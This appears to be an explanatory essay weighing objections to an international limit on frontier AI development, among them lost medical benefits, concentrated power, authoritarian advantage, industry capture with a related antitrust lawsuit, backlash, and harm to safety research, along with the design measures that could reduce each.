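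Expert opinion does not settle which column applies. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. In surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes, which include disasters short of extinction. Nobody has measured how much of the risk a year of research removes. Under Gan's assumptions, a year in which companies use 5 per cent of their compute for safety removes 64 per cent of the risk, which is enough to justify delay everywhere in the table except the bottom right corner.

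Counting years of life instead of lives usually favours delay, because medicine often saves people who are already old, whereas a catastrophe would also kill children. The exception is if superintelligence would let everyone live for centuries, as in Bostrom's timing model.

Money can be compared with risk in a similar way. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. On that valuation, a delay that costs a tenth of one year's GDP is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points. Delay would cost much more if AI were about to double the economy every year, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario. But people who are already rich gain less from extra income and still value survival as much as ever.

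Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting. Bostrom (2003) cites a speculative estimate that at least 10⁴⁶ potential lives are lost for each century of delay in settling space. Yet he concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, because the resources of space will last far longer.

People would give up less under a limit if they could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from other AI. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, hopes that "tool AI", which is less general or less autonomous, can provide them. Carlsmith expects people to give up more than Aguirre hopes. If Carlsmith is right, people could still use existing models and specialised medical systems under a limit, but these would prevent fewer deaths than superintelligence could.

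All of this assumes that governments would end the limit when another year of it was no longer worthwhile, and they might not. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. When the launch date arrives, the risk is immediate and the benefits are mostly distant, so leaders postpone the launch, and their successors may do the same. Competition normally prevents this because somebody else goes ahead, but an effective global limit would remove that competition.

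### Concentrated power

A body able to stop AI everywhere would need enough power to overrule the strongest governments and companies. That body, or the few projects it allowed to continue, would control what may be the most valuable technology in the world, with no higher authority to restrain them. An effective limit might therefore end in lasting tyranny. The blogger thedavidsj argues in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that people would call control of the world's compute draconian in any other context, and that creating it is especially dangerous while democracies are weakening.

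This is Carlsmith's most prominent worry about restraint, but he doesn't apply it to most national regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers still compete. An AI regulator could likewise review each company's evidence that its next model is safe, keep the details secret, and approve or refuse the model without controlling it.

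This arrangement fails between rival states because no third party is neutral. If American developers had to explain their methods to an international agency with Chinese staff, the US government would assume that the Chinese government had learned those methods. Two possible responses would each concentrate control of AI. Governments might merge their projects so that there were no secrets left to protect, or one country might try to become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else.

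Supporters can reply that AI may also concentrate power without a limit. One company or government might get so far ahead that nobody could restrain it, and a slower pace would give courts, parliaments and rival states time to prepare. Carlsmith thinks this argument could persuade even governments that don't believe in misalignment, since they too have reason to fear a rival's military supremacy. He leaves open whether power would be more concentrated with a limit or without one.

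Governments can enforce a limit without creating a single world regulator. Each country could license its own developers under matching laws, with foreign inspectors checking only that the limit holds. If an international body is necessary, Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent institutions, publishing what they do, and adding sunset clauses that end their powers unless governments renew them. A fixed ceiling also gives officials less discretion than case-by-case approvals. Officials count chips and computing time, and nobody has to judge a rival's secret safety evidence until governments want to raise the ceiling.

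Bostrom warns that a national pause may exempt the armed forces, which would move development out of public view and make an AI-assisted coup more likely. An international agreement that bans all new frontier systems could avoid this if inspectors can enter military sites.

### Advantage to authoritarian states

1. Leading in AI brings military and economic power.
2. Developers in democracies are ahead at present.
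3. A ceiling stops the leader first and lets the others catch up.
4. So even a limit that everyone obeys shifts power towards authoritarian states.

Koonin adds that people worried about bias and surveillance should want democracies to lead, because courts, journalists and campaigners can pressure developers only in open societies. He would make American leadership a policy goal in itself.

Some supporters of limits reply that no dictatorship could be as bad as extinction, or that nobody could control a superintelligence, so it hardly matters who builds one. Carlsmith doubts that either reply justifies ignoring the danger of permanent authoritarian rule.

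A better reply compares the two dangers. Say that without a limit there is a 15 per cent risk of extinction, and authoritarian states end up dominant in a fifth of the futures that people survive. With a limit the risk is 5 per cent, but authoritarian states dominate in three tenths of those futures:

| | No limit | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Extinction** | 15% | 5% |
| **Authoritarian states dominate** | 17% | 28.5% |
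| **Democracies dominate** | 68% | 66.5% |

In this example the limit barely reduces the chance of a democratic future. It mostly replaces extinction with authoritarian dominance, so it is worthwhile for anyone who values a world under authoritarian states more than about 13 per cent (1.5/11.5) as much as a democratic one. If the limit reduced extinction risk by only one point and shifted the balance between democracy and authoritarianism just as much, that threshold would rise to about 90 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that someone can hate dictatorship and still favour a limit if it makes AI much safer.

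Democracies could instead build a decisive lead and then set the terms. Carlsmith discusses 2024 proposals of this kind by Amodei and Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. This approach protects democracies from an authoritarian rival but increases the danger of concentrated power. Carlsmith is particularly wary of plans that depend on AI-powered military dominance, even by a democratic coalition.

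### Capture by the leading companies

A limit could protect the leading AI companies' profits more than it protects the public. Regulators need these companies' help to understand frontier AI, and the companies gain from rules that are easy for them to follow and hard for newcomers. They may also gain from agreeing to slow down together, since each can then spend less on racing the others.

Karpf thinks Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators are paid as much, the money will probably come from people invested in the company's success, and if they earn a fifth of that, they will eventually apply for jobs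 there.

Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He argues that bank supervisors do better because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Amodei's November proposals would give the evaluators legal backing but do not settle who should pay them or where they may work afterwards.

Others object to the companies coordinating at all. In September Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which bars competitors from making agreements that harm consumers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". They want a formal structure for safety talks until the government takes the lead.

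On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the United States. Amodei had published his first pacing essay on September 12, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it the same day. The plaintiffs say this amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the July statement by AI company employees as an earlier sign of coordination.

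The plaintiffs object to rivals privately agreeing on restraint, but not to each company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The companies did not immediately comment on the suit. Before the suit, Altman had welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need an exemption or new law to begin safety work. Senator Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption.

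Public statements of agreement may not amount to a binding deal, and the companies have since slowed to different degrees. But fear of a lawsuit can discourage useful cooperation as well as collusion. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources among the activities that companies might avoid. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that Congress protect specific kinds of safety work, perhaps by copying an existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. American antitrust agencies asked in February 2026 whether to replace their withdrawn guidance on collaboration between competitors, according to a comment published by George Mason University's Mercatus Center.

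These remedies are better suited to sharing safety information than to agreeing to slow down. Companies that agree to release less capable products look much more like a cartel, even if their motives are good. Governments can avoid the problem by setting the limit themselves, which the plaintiffs would accept.

A badly chosen rule could also ruin the leading AI companies or favour them. A ceiling at today's frontier would stop the leaders while smaller rivals caught up, and the leaders might lose most of their advantage. Huamani reports that Trump asked why AI executives would want regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Karpf fears instead that regulation would favour the leading companies. An expensive licence, or a rule allowing only existing frontier companies to continue, would protect them.

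### Backlash

People will tolerate only so much restraint. If governments use up that tolerance on a limit that restricts harmless work, voters may refuse a better one later. Bostrom describes several ways this could happen. Companies might spend their time on paperwork that reduces no risk. A pause could cause a recession and make people more hostile to each other. AI companies might unite to defend themselves, play down the dangers and cut support for safety researchers. Some campaigners could become violent and make it harder to discuss any rule calmly.

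An effective limit may also look unnecessary. If no catastrophe happens, voters cannot tell whether the limit prevented one, but they know they are still waiting for treatments and jobs.

Bostrom fears that if people ignore calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, they will stop listening to those who gave the warning. Events since 2023 are mildly reassuring on this point. Three years after the leading labs ignored the 2023 open letter, some of their own employees and executives were asking for the means to slow down. But an actual limit might provoke far more anger than the letter, which burdened nobody because it was ignored. Bostrom also notes that a failed campaign can do some good, for instance by making funding for safety research look like a moderate alternative.

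Governments can lower the risk of backlash by starting with dangers that tests or incidents have demonstrated, and by not restricting ordinary products. They could also regularly publish what researchers have learned during the limit, which would at least let voters judge whether the time was used well.

### Harm to safety research

Most supporters want a limit so that researchers have time to make AI safe. But much safety research requires advanced models and many chips, and some of it also makes AI more capable. A strict limit could therefore prevent the safety research it was meant to allow time for.

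One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind those people prefer. Researchers concerned about AI safety helped develop it, and it also made chatbots much more useful. Koonin now includes it among the published methods that anyone can use to build capable AI. An inspector deciding in advance would have had good reasons both to allow the research and to block it.

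Carlsmith thinks a good limit should stop dangerous development, allow safety research to continue, and provide a way to approve the next stage. He places most of his hope in AI systems that do alignment research themselves, because human researchers are few and slow. That would require a lot of inference compute and access to fairly capable models. An indefinite shutdown of nearly all AI development would be simpler to enforce but would allow little of this research.

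Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two leading figures at MIRI, would answer that today's researchers are not clever enough to solve alignment in any case. They favour using the time to enhance human intelligence so that smarter people can do the work later. If they are right, banning present alignment research loses little. But Carlsmith expects most biological methods to take more than ten years, including the time the enhanced people would need to do the research. A detailed computer copy of a human brain is another possibility, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the technology. This plan would therefore need a very long limit, during which more people would die and someone would have more time to abuse the powers that enforce it.

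The alternative is to allow safety research under supervision. Governments could reserve part of each monitored data centre for it and give outside researchers access to the strongest permitted models. Reviewers could vet experiments that might improve capabilities before researchers ran them. Governments would still have to decide whether to publish the results, a question critics also raised about Plan A.

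Interpretability research, a branch of safety research, could also make a limit easier to enforce. Its researchers try to work out what a neural network has learned and how it will behave in new conditions. Inspectors who understood models better would rely less on crude measures such as training compute. Koonin, who opposes a comprehensive treaty, wants governments to fund this research.

### What design can change

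| Objection | What governments can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Lost benefits** | Keep existing models and specialised medical AI in use; decide each year whether to continue | Some people still die waiting |
| **Concentrated power** | Use matching national laws, separate oversight bodies and sunset clauses | Someone must be able to stop the strongest developers |
| **Advantage to authoritarian states** | Apply the same ceiling to every country, including its armed forces | The leader may lose part of its lead |
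| **Capture** | Set the rules in public, pay evaluators from public funds and restrict their later jobs | Regulators still need the companies' knowledge |
| **Backlash** | Aim at demonstrated dangers and publish what researchers learn | Success can make the limit look unnecessary |
| **Harm to safety research** | Reserve compute and model access for it | Some safety methods also improve capabilities |

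Some of these measures reduce one risk but increase another. A sunset clause makes it harder for officials to keep their powers, but it may end the limit before AI is safe. If several bodies must agree before development resumes, no single one can favour its own country's companies, but any of them can prolong the limit by refusing. Giving more researchers access to strong models speeds up safety work but also makes leaks more likely.

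Any limit that restricts useful capabilities will delay their benefits, however it is designed. An effective limit also requires power to enforce it. Governments can divide that power and make it temporary, but it must still be enough to stop a determined state or company. The other four problems depend more on the details, and good rules could make each of them fairly small.

Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1 per cent and expects that risk to fall slowly should oppose even a well-designed limit, unless they give great weight to future generations. If they put the risk at 15 per cent, another year of delay is easy to justify by counting lives alone, but it is harder to judge whether the institutions needed to enforce the delay would be safe to create.
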